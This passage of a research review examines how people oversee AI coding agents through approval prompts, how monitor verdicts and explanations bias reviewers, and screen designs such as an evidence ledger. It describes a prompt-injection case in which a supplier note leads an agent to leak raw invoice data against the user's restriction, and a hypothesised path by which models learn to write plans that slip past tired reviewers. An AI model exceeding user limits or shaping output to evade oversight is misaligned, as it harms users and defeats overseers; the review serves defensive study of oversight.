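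Developers who knew about the dangers were more likely to skip close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and how they had joined the survey.

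Developers who give agents more freedom also tend to approve more actions without close review, and they may come across more incidents as a result, so the finding doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. Still, it is a poor sign for the awareness requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because these developers were aware of risks and still approved actions without reading them.

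Developers seem to watch mainly for whether an agent is doing the job they gave it, which helps explain the gap between plans and prompts. Asked in the survey why they step in while an agent is working, 65% of developers said because it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

People also supervise agents in ways other than clicking on prompts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers also set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Reviewing the result lets developers fix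 bad code, but not recall a file the agent has already sent.

### How much people catch under better conditions

People can do considerably better than 13.6%, as three other studies show. Their tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

| Study | Reviewers | What they had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | A clearly dangerous command | One per session | 13.6% |
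| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Hidden defects in an agent's code | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Yan | 34 people without a software background | Actions beyond the assigned task | 7 of 18 actions | About 60% |
| Wauters | Players of an online game | Threats among an agent's commands | About 34% of commands | About 66% |

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026), in the last row, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or blocked an agent's commands against the clock. The players knew that threats were coming, and about a third of the commands were threats. While 35.2% of players caught every threat, some did so by blocking commands indiscriminately, and only 20.8% caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Wauters warns that threats are rare in real work. People may catch more threats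 when they expect to see them, just as the radiologists missed fewer cancers when half the cases had cancer.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. One group decided on all 18 actions, spending about eight seconds on each, and approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the task. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since 30 of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome. Without that action, the approval rate falls to about 32%.

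In another group of 44 people, a model had already let eight harmless actions through, so the participants decided on only ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. The prompts gave no recommendation. This group approved 46.1% of the excessive actions, slightly more than the first group, though chance could explain the difference. Reviewers might take the lack of approval from the model as a warning, but fewer and more selective prompts did not make this group noticeably stricter.

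In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people review an agent's code rather than its actions. In two of six tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the visible checks did not detect. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. When they missed one, they usually rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. The passing checks may have worked much like a "safe" verdict, even though participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

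Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. After the participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, perhaps because of the feedback, though practice could also explain the rise.

Participants' alertness seemed to fade quickly after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came in between. The tasks varied in difficulty and the numbers are small, so this is only weak evidence and doesn't establish how long the alertness lasts.

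### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that scrutiny starts low and declines further, because "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, users have to pursue their own goal while supervising the agent. The agent produces more material than they can follow, and after enough approval prompts they stop reading what they approve. They also lose skill as they do less of the work themselves, which is Bainbridge's irony of automation.

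Training could make the problem worse. Developers often use people's approvals and ratings to improve their models. If tired reviewers approve whatever has a fluent summary, a model may learn to write confident, simplified plans that are easy to skim, and reviewers would find it even harder to object. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not claim to have observed it in a deployed agent.

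They also answer three objections:

- People may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for authority to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.
- Better explanations and logs may solve the problem. They agree in part, but argue that explanations can increase misplaced trust and that no screen cures fatigue from long sessions.
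- Better-aligned agents may not need supervision. They reply that nobody has shown this yet, and that training on human preferences relies on the same weakened judgment.

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger case for fatigue than for lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's testers caught less later in a session, which fits fatigue, but a rest might restore their attention. For lasting harm, Mitchell and colleagues rely on evidence from other kinds of automation, people's own reports and early findings such as lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. If using agents weakened people's ability to check them, heavy users might be expected to miss more. Dissanayake and colleagues found no association between experience with agents and the share of hidden defects fixed, although 36 people are too few to rule one out. A convincing test would follow the same reviewers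 for months and regularly measure how well they judge without help.

### How well the radiology findings transfer

A mistaken "safe" verdict on an approval screen might do more or less damage than the software's misses did in Nottingham. In the table, "overestimate" means the radiology studies probably exaggerate how many harmful actions such verdicts would let through, and "underestimate" means the opposite.

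| Factor | Radiology studies | Approving agent actions | Radiology figure is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Specialists, or doctors training to be | Anyone from senior programmers to people with no software background | An underestimate for inexperienced reviewers |
| Time per case | 25 to 34 seconds per case with AI in Nottingham | About 8 seconds per action in the study by Yan | An overestimate |
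| Frequency of true problems | Cancer in 40 of 60 cases in Nottingham | Harmful actions are rare | An overestimate |
| Access to the evidence | The whole image is on the screen | Often one line of code, with the file or script elsewhere | An overestimate if the danger is out of reach; an underestimate if finding it takes an optional step |
| Feedback on errors | Biopsies and later screening reveal many mistakes | Reviewers rarely hear about harmful approvals | An underestimate |
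| Habituation | A limited set of test cases | Dozens or hundreds of prompts a day | An overestimate |
| Shared weaknesses | The software plays no part in causing the disease | Monitor and agent may be similar models that misread the same instruction | An underestimate |

Haste, the rarity of bad actions and habituation all reduce how many bad actions people catch unaided, so a wrong verdict can do less further harm. In Anthropic's figures, people caught about 5% of the commands that the check missed. Even if a label made them approve every one of those commands, their catch rate could fall by only about five percentage points, compared with 32 for the Nottingham readers.

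Inexperience and poor feedback, by contrast, make people more likely to follow a wrong verdict. Weaknesses shared by the agent and the monitor affect how often verdicts are wrong, not how strongly people respond to them. Anthropic's monitor failed mostly by misjudging what the user had consented to, and the agent may have overstepped for the same reason. If both tend to make the same mistake, "safe" labels will be least reliable on the actions that go wrong. None of these studies measured how common such shared mistakes are.

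Access to the evidence could matter most in practice. If the prompt shows only a command that runs a hidden script, the reviewer can't catch the danger with or without a label. But if the danger is in a file the reviewer could open, like the salary sheet in the first section, a "safe" label can remove the reason to open it. Radiologists are less tempted to skip the evidence because the whole image is already in front of them.

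The radiology findings very probably overstate how much automated verdicts weaken human review of routine prompts in a coding session, because people catch few bad actions there even without a verdict. That low catch rate matters more than everything else in the table. We can't conclude the same about a skilled reviewer who receives a few requests a day and can open every file, since that person may catch much more without a verdict.

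### Is there any scrutiny left to protect?

Anthropic's experiment could be taken as a reason to stop worrying about automation bias on approval screens. The testers blocked only six commands that the check allowed, so mistaken "safe" labels could have led them to wrongly approve at most six more. They also approved 800 commands that the check would have blocked. If "block" labels had led them to reject just 1% of those, the eight additional blocks would have outnumbered the six that could have been lost. Radiologists had far more unaided skill to lose, and many still did better overall with AI.

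The opposing view is that low scrutiny is a reason to improve human review rather than dismiss it. Claude Code's check blocks the actions it flags, as does the model that reviews actions in Kiro. People therefore don't need to catch the 937 commands that the check caught, and they add protection only by catching the 116 it missed. If a company sent its reviewers fewer requests and more evidence, and they caught two-thirds of the misses, about the rate in the game, they would catch 77 commands. If "safe" labels then reduced their catches by 45%, the same proportion as in Nottingham, about 35 more harmful commands would get through.

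The first view fits the evidence better for prompts that interrupt someone every few minutes. Reviewers who approve nearly everything have little independent judgment for a verdict to distort, and a warning might at least make them stop. The second view better suits escalations as this report uses the term, where a person is supposed to provide a check that the monitor can't. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

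Products are already moving towards this second kind of review. Giri and Raina report that in a week of use inside Amazon, Kiro's model passed about 2% of the actions it reviewed to a person, because Kiro prompts the user only when the model can't reach a verdict. Kiro also goes back to prompting the user after three steps in a row with a blocked action, and includes the reason in the prompt. In one example, the screen shows the user that the safety check flagged the command. People who see so few requests may be much more alert than Anthropic's testers were after 50 prompts, but Giri and Raina give no figure for how many harmful actions these users catch.

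## Showing a label, a confidence score, an explanation or only evidence

An approval screen can show a reviewer all or part of the monitor's verdict. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the parts separately in a fact-checking task, on the cases where their AI's confidence was lowest.

### Leaving the doubtful cases to people

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct. Participants, called raters, came from the recruitment website Prolific and had no special skill in fact-checking.

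The team trained a version of Gemini to check sentences in steps. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out word-for-word quotations, explains what they imply for each claim and then gives an overall judgment. The team ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and kept the most common judgment. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this judgment, so it could range from 50% to 100%.

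The AI was right more often when its confidence was higher. This made it possible to use confidence-based routing, where the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. People judged the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower.

| | The 280 least certain sentences | The other 1,638 | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% right | about 92% | 87.7% |
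| Unaided people, by majority vote | 71.3% | about 82% | 80.6% |
| Routing | 71.3% (people decide) | about 92% (AI decides) | 89.3% |

The figures in the middle column follow from the other two. Routing beat the AI alone because people's accuracy fell much less than the AI's on the difficult sentences. The gain of 1.6 points may be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

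### Nine displays on the hardest sentences

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI's work could still help people on sentences where people were better than the AI. They recruited ten separate groups, with an average of 72 raters each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different combinations of these parts:

- search results, with short extracts from each web page
- evidence, meaning the quotations the AI had selected (always shown with the search results)
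- reasoning, a list of the claims in the sentence with an explanation of how the evidence bears on each
- judgments, such as "Accurate"
- confidence, such as "low (65%)".

One of the nine groups saw a debate, in which the AI argued in one column that the sentence was accurate and in another that it was inaccurate.

| Display | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
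| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No reliable change | No reliable change |

These are averages for individual raters, so the unaided score is lower than the majority vote of 71.3%. A chart caption in the paper gives the unaided score as 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the breakdown by whether the AI was right or wrong. The 45% can be calculated from the other two figures in its row.

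Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments gained about 15 points where the AI was right and lost about 16 where it was wrong. That loss is over-reliance in the strict sense. Showing only the evidence produced roughly half of the gain with no measurable loss.

Which display is better therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. If these gains and losses stayed the same on other sentences, the display with judgments would do better than evidence alone as long as the AI erred on fewer than about 26% of them. It erred on 12% of all the sentences but on 39.5% of the 280. Consistent with this, Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller displays did better than evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident. But on those sentences the AI alone was more accurate than people with any display, so there was little reason to involve a person. A company that tests its approval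 screen on all of an agent's actions could easily choose a display that makes review of the escalated ones worse.

### Was the judgment or the reasoning to blame?

Raters were reliably less accurate on cases the AI got wrong when they saw a judgment with reasoning, a confidence score, or both. Neither a judgment alone nor reasoning without a judgment lowered their accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

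These results don't show that a bare label is safe. On the sentences the AI got wrong, the displays whose effects missed statistical significance cut the odds of a right answer by between 16% and 29%. The judgment with a confidence score, whose effect counted as over-reliance, cut them by 30%. With around 70 raters in each group, the experiment could not distinguish a 29% cut from a 30% one. Reasoning without a judgment may also reveal the judgment, because a rater who reads that multiple sources confirm a claim can infer that the AI judged it "Accurate".

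Evidence can be sound even when the AI's conclusion is wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest this is one reason raters who saw evidence did no worse on cases the AI got wrong. In the salary example, a note about the second sheet is useful even beside a mistaken "likely safe" label. But if the monitor never opened the file, an evidence-only display would also omit the second sheet, and a list of harmless facts might still reassure the reviewer. The experiment did not test how raters responded to incomplete evidence.

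Raters took longer on each sentence with any of the displays than without help, and much longer with evidence, perhaps because they followed the links. If the benefit of evidence comes from that extra reading, reviewers who spend eight seconds on each request will probably not get it.

The debate had no clear effect, since the apparent loss of about two points could be due to chance. The AI had no training in arguing both sides, and the debate put twice as much text on the screen as any other display, so many raters may have ignored it. This makes it a weak test of debate as a method, but it suggests that reviewers shown two long arguments may not read both.

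### How much the evidence display adds

Evidence beat no help by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.023). But the researchers compared nine displays with the unaided group, and if those comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in five. Evidence reliably beat the debate and the judgment with confidence, but its lead over the display with reasoning and judgments could be due to chance. The difference on the AI's mistakes, 64% against about 45%, is a much stronger reason to prefer evidence.

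The team next collected enough evidence-aided ratings to take majority votes. Combining these votes with routing gave 91.3% accuracy on all 1,918 sentences, compared with 89.3% for routing with unaided people. Some of the two-point gain may come from practice, because the unaided ratings came from the first wave of the study, while the evidence-aided ones came later and from a pool that included people who had already practised.

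The final wave makes that more likely, because by then unaided raters from the same pool had improved from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 sentences.

| Final wave | Individual raters on the 280 sentences | Routing with majority votes, all sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | No reliable change | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence | 70.0% | 88.9% |

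Evidence no longer helped, and the full display made raters reliably worse than they were alone, which is the second meaning of "degrades". This is probably because the AI helped practised raters less when it was right but hurt them just as much when it was wrong. Skilled reviewers of agent actions are probably closer to these raters than to the beginners. Evidence may offer them little beyond convenience, but a full verdict could do real damage to their accuracy on the cases a monitor finds hardest.

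### A bare label, a box and a permanent record

Radiologists had more trouble with bare labels than DeepMind's raters did. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decide whether each patient needed a CT scan for possible lung cancer. In the last three sessions, each X-ray was marked "Normal" or "Abnormal", supposedly by an AI program, and the experimenter also read the result aloud. The researchers had chosen the results themselves, giving a false "Normal" to four patients with cancer and a false "Abnormal" to eight healthy patients.

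In one of the sessions with AI, a box marked the suspicious area whenever the label was "Abnormal". The sessions also differed in whether the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would stay on the patient's file or be deleted.

| Session | Cancers missed, of the 4 labelled "Normal" | False alarms, on the 8 labelled "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Label only, result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
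| Label only, result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Label and box, result kept | 20.7% | 80.5% |

A single wrong word led these radiologists to miss about 33% of cancers, compared with about 3% when they read alone. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the analysis included only five radiologists, so each percentage is based on 20 readings. Everyone also read without AI first, which adds to the uncertainty, but an increase this large is hard to explain by the order of sessions alone.

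Bernstein and colleagues conclude that a box reduces the harm, because misses fell from 33.0% to 20.7%, a difference of two or three readings, when the program drew boxes. But the program drew boxes only on images it labelled "Abnormal", so for the four cancers the program missed, the screen looked the same with or without this feature. The researchers suggest that boxes on other images saved effort, which left radiologists more attention for the images labelled "Normal". But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same images for the fourth time and may have grown more suspicious of the labels. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

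Boxes can also make people quicker to agree with an AI. In one study, 220 American physicians each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some saw a box around the area behind the AI's diagnosis, and others saw a typical example of the disease for comparison. The physicians who saw boxes agreed with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong. When the advice was right, they gave the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw examples. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

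A box shows physicians where to look, which makes checking quicker, so their speed alone doesn't prove that they skipped the check. But a quick look at the marked spot is a poor way to catch advice that is wrong because the disease is somewhere else. The type of explanation made no measurable difference to how useful the physicians found the advice or how confident they felt, so asking reviewers which screen they prefer may not reveal which one misleads them.

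Keeping the AI's result on file made radiologists more likely to repeat its false alarms (86.0%, compared with 80.5% when they expected the result to be deleted). The difference is about two readings in 40, and the similar difference in missed cancers could be due to chance. Still, the finding fits what the radiologists in Munich said about feeling legally obliged to follow up a mark they doubted. Nobody could be sued in the experiment, so the pressure in a hospital may well be greater. A company that logs every verdict beside the reviewer's decision creates the same pressure to agree, but it needs those logs to find out when its monitor was wrong.

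### Do confidence scores help people decide when to trust?

Raters in the DeepMind experiment over-relied on the AI's judgments even when they saw its confidence scores. In principle, a score lets a reviewer follow the monitor when its confidence is high and think harder when it is low. The scores in this experiment reflected the AI's uncertainty. Its confidence on the 280 sentences was never above 62%, which is only somewhat better than a coin toss on a question with two possible answers. Adding the score to the display with reasoning and judgments left accuracy about the same where the AI was right (84%, compared with 86% without the score). Where the AI was wrong, raters still did much worse than the unaided group.

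Raters could learn little from the confidence score because routing had already left them with only the doubtful judgments. Across all 1,918 sentences, the score separates judgments that are almost certainly right from doubtful ones, but a rater learns little from seeing 55% on one doubtful judgment and 60% on another. The same would happen on an approval screen where reviewers see only requests on which the monitor is unsure.

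Even when a confidence score isn't used for routing, showing it may not improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people followed high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but made no better decisions overall. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for the participants, so knowing when to distrust it did not give them a better answer. The paper also reports that hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without improving accuracy. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examined when people switch to an AI's answer in a quiz-like task and found that confidence did not strongly predict switching.

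Results from radiology look more favourable. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports an experiment that Jiyoung Song and colleagues published in August 2026. Ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from large language models (LLMs). High model confidence was associated with nearly four times the odds of what the researchers call adequate interaction between reader and model. The association was weaker among experts.

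This finding doesn't establish that seeing a score makes people more discerning. A model tends to be more confident when it is right, so readers who would follow any suggestion can still seem to be using the model well when its confidence is high. The two models in this experiment also differed in accuracy. The one that worked from radiologists' written descriptions was right on 76% of cases, and the one that worked from the images was right on 27%.

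On current evidence, confidence scores are more useful for deciding who should judge a case than for helping that person judge it. A reviewer who sees a score of 60% knows that something may be wrong, but not what to look at.

### When an explanation helps checking

Unlike a score, an explanation can show which step went wrong. Whether people find that step seems to depend on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* when they gave people visual puzzles and logic questions. In the puzzles, people had to work out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. The logic questions came from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

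| Shown with the AI's answer | Response | Visual puzzles | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written explanation | Accepted a right answer | 84.2% | 89.2% |
| AI-written explanation | Corrected a wrong answer | 16.2% | 47.5% |
| Probability of each option | Accepted a right answer | 75.8% | 55.0% |
| Probability of each option | Corrected a wrong answer | 37.5% | 35.0% |

On the logic questions, people who saw AI-written explanations were 72.5% accurate, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 60% for the AI alone. The explanations helped people both accept right answers and correct wrong ones, which few displays in this section did. On the puzzles, people corrected the AI's errors least often when they saw explanations, although the differences between displays could be due to chance.

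In a separate experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy was 37.0% working alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence barely changed after they saw the answer but rose after they saw the explanation. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar result from Steyvers and colleagues. In their experiments with 301 people, longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

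The contrast most likely arises because explanations of logic questions are easier to check. A logic question shows all its premises on screen as text, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with them. An explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes in words, and verifying it takes nearly as much work as solving the puzzle. The two tasks also used different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the logic questions, so better-written explanations could account for part of the difference.

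In a larger experiment, radiologists also did best with step-by-step explanations. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 American radiologists and gave each 20 cases with a short history and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats.

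| Format | AI right | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases with both correct and incorrect explanations. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists being better able to spot the AI's errors.

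The researchers' own figures only partly support that account. Radiologists followed the AI's wrong diagnoses about as often when it gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave hardly any explanation. The difference was larger for correct diagnoses, which they accepted more often with step-by-step reasoning, but the AI also happened to be right more often in that format. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after adjusting for whether the AI was right, but not when the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. Explanations in this experiment seem mainly to have reduced under-reliance on the AI.

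The ranked list did worst, even though it was the format that offered alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look like a complete set, so a physician stops considering anything else. If a monitor lists the risks it has checked, a reviewer may likewise stop looking for others and miss a real risk that isn't on the list.

Explanations also helped radiologists in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. The radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, and their average accuracy on diseased and healthy images was 83.8% with an AI that explained its output and 79.1% with one that didn't. Both groups found 90.4% of the disease, so the improvement apparently came from fewer false alarms. An explanation that only prevents false alarms would help reviewers of agent actions avoid some needless rejections, but would not lower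 the unsafe approval rate.

### When an explanation only persuades

Song and colleagues measured persuasion directly by rating the quality of each rationale, the model's stated reasons for its diagnosis. According to AuntMinnie, when the rationale was of higher quality, readers had 21% lower odds of rejecting a correct suggestion but 71% higher odds of accepting a wrong one.

In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a solitary fibrous tumour in her chest wall. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma and described the appearance of the mass on the scan in convincing detail. The rationale scored four out of five for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another case, three of the five readers first chose a wrong diagnosis, but all five chose the right one after reading an excellent rationale. Being persuaded would have felt much the same to readers in both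 cases.

Greater expertise cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 46%. This fits the earlier finding that experience protects people when it lets them work out the answer themselves. Beginners can confirm only that the description matches the image, whereas an expert can also judge whether the described features point to one tumour rather than another.

An explanation of an agent's action is most useful when everything that matters to the decision is already on the reviewer's screen, as it was in the logic questions. When the danger is in an unopened file, a fluent explanation mainly persuades the reviewer. In the salary example, the reviewer can confirm from the employee's message that the user asked for the figures to go to this firm, but the explanation omits the second sheet. Checking each stated step catches false statements and bad logic, but not missing facts like this one.

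Tying explanations to evidence should help, but citations alone are not enough. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. In the DeepMind display, the reasoning cited numbered quotations on the same screen, but raters still followed it and made errors that were less common when they saw only the quotations. They may have relied on the reasoning instead of reading the quotations.

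### Will people read the evidence?

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use evidence and explanations together. They asked 208 online workers to assess eight claims each. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict, its certainty and two documents they could click to open. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third no real explanation. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

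In every condition, people most often named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed weak or flawed. The more people trusted the AI, the more they relied on its explanations rather than the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this experiment, reports that people did not over-rely on the AI more with explanations than without them, and that they often used evidence to catch explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

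This result is more encouraging than the DeepMind result, but narrower. Everyone in the experiment saw the verdict and its certainty, so the comparison shows the effect of adding an explanation but not how the verdict itself affected people's judgment. The evidence that participants caught misleading explanations is also self-reported.

The pilot sessions may be just as informative for people who design approval screens. Warren and colleagues first asked participants whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. After three sessions, they noticed that people concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. Because the researchers wanted to study how people use AI output, they changed the question to whether to use the prediction and set a limit of five minutes per claim. An organisation that wants independent scrutiny could ask reviewers about the action rather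 than the monitor's verdict on it. Three people are too few to prove that this works, but testing it would take little effort.

Where the evidence is placed also affects whether people look at it. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an AI's answers linked to sources, and participants clicked a link only 22–28% of the time. The links still reduced over-reliance, possibly because seeing respectable sources influenced people who never read them. That influence helps only when the sources are trustworthy.

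### Warnings and rewards

The DeepMind raters were warned repeatedly that the assistant could be wrong, but over-reliance still occurred. Before starting, they read that the assistant was still learning, could make mistakes and should be viewed critically. Its box was titled "Experimental" and included a note that the contents could be misleading. Every judgment was presented as "predicted" and possibly incorrect. The word "Verify" had likewise made no difference to Skitka's students.

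The experiment shows that warnings are not sufficient to prevent over-reliance. They might still have reduced it, but the experiment can't show whether they did because no group saw the same displays without them. Their insufficiency is to be expected, because a general warning applies equally to right and wrong verdicts, so at best it makes people more sceptical of both, as hedged wording does. A specific warning, such as "the monitor did not open the attachment", gives the reviewer something particular to check. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations of where and why an AI might fail improved reliance more than general explanations of its reasoning.

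Jain and colleagues also tested a financial incentive, doubling raters' pay for a session if they got at least 80% of their answers right. Among unaided raters, the offer raised accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, so they evidently could have tried harder without it. With the same offer, raters who saw evidence, reasoning and judgments were still far less accurate on those sentences than unaided raters, while those who saw only search results and evidence did about as well as unaided raters.

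## Approval screens that show what an action will do

A monitor can help a reviewer by showing what an action would do, without giving a verdict. In the Google DeepMind experiment, beginners who saw only quoted evidence did better overall and no worse where the AI was wrong. Evidence about an agent's action is harder to present than a few quotations, because much of it may be in the agent's earlier steps.

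### A permitted step that breaks an instruction

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a paper from November 2026, illustrates the difficulty with an example about supplier invoices. A user asks an agent to reconcile the invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A note from one supplier contains an attacker's instructions, which lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the email tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. A reviewer who sees only this request cannot tell that it breaks the user's instruction.

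The paper's proposed remedy is the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen backed by a monitor that records which files the agent reads and what it makes from them. The screen follows four principles:

- It quotes the user's original restriction word for word.
- It shows the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from the monitor's records and not from the agent's description. If any of these change after the review, the software checks again.
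- It states the combined effect of the request and the earlier steps. In the example, it says that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would pass it to the auditor.
- It links each claim to the recorded events behind it, which the reviewer can open, and shows missing evidence as missing.

The screen never calls the action a violation. The reviewer has to compare the stated consequence with the restriction and decide.

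### Four screens compared

The researchers tested the ledger on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people using each of four screens. Each volunteer decided on six harmful and six legitimate requests, for 960 decisions in all. The first screen was an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, meaning the details the agent passes to the tool. The third added the user's original instruction and a full log of events in time order, and the fourth was the ledger.

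| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests rejected | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell from 66 out of 120 with the ordinary prompt to 39 out of 120 with the full log. That total drop is hard to attribute to chance, although the drop at either of the two steps alone could be due to chance. Participants also answered more comprehension questions correctly, up from 57.1% to 76.7%.

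The ledger contained the same facts as the log, so the last step tested only the effect of reorganising them. Participants approved 29 harmful requests with the ledger and 39 with the log. After adjustment for the type of task and other factors, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may therefore have had no effect on approvals of harmful requests, or may have increased them slightly.

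The ledger reduced unsafe approvals by about 9 points for requests that were harmful only because of earlier steps, and by about 8 points for requests whose harm was visible in the request itself. If the ledger helps by assembling the agent's history, the difference should have been larger. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either screen. These groups are small, but the results don't support the idea that a single sentence can convey a long chain of events.

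### What the extra information costs

The median decision took twice as long with the ledger as with the ordinary prompt, and participants reported much more effort. The ledger was about five seconds faster than the log, with a similar workload. A reviewer who spends eight seconds on each request, as the participants in Yan's study did, could not use either the ledger or the log properly.

Participants also rejected more legitimate requests, 17 out of 120 with the ledger and 10 with the ordinary prompt, though this difference could be due to chance. They rejected 37 more harmful requests with the ledger, so they were not simply rejecting more of everything. But half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, which makes extra rejections look less of a problem than they would if harmful requests were rarer.

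Suppose instead that 20 out of 1,000 requests are harmful and that reviewers approve and reject at the same rates as in the experiment.

| | Ordinary prompt | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 11 | 5 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 82 | 139 |
| Right decisions | 90.7% | 85.6% |

The ledger had the highest overall accuracy in the experiment, 80.8% compared with 68.3% for the ordinary prompt, but the ordinary prompt is more accurate when harmful requests are rare. Even then, the ledger would be worth using if one harmful approval did more damage than about nine needless rejections, which is plausible for leaked invoices. It would add nearly five hours of reviewing per 1,000 requests, so it suits a small number of serious escalations far better than routine prompts.

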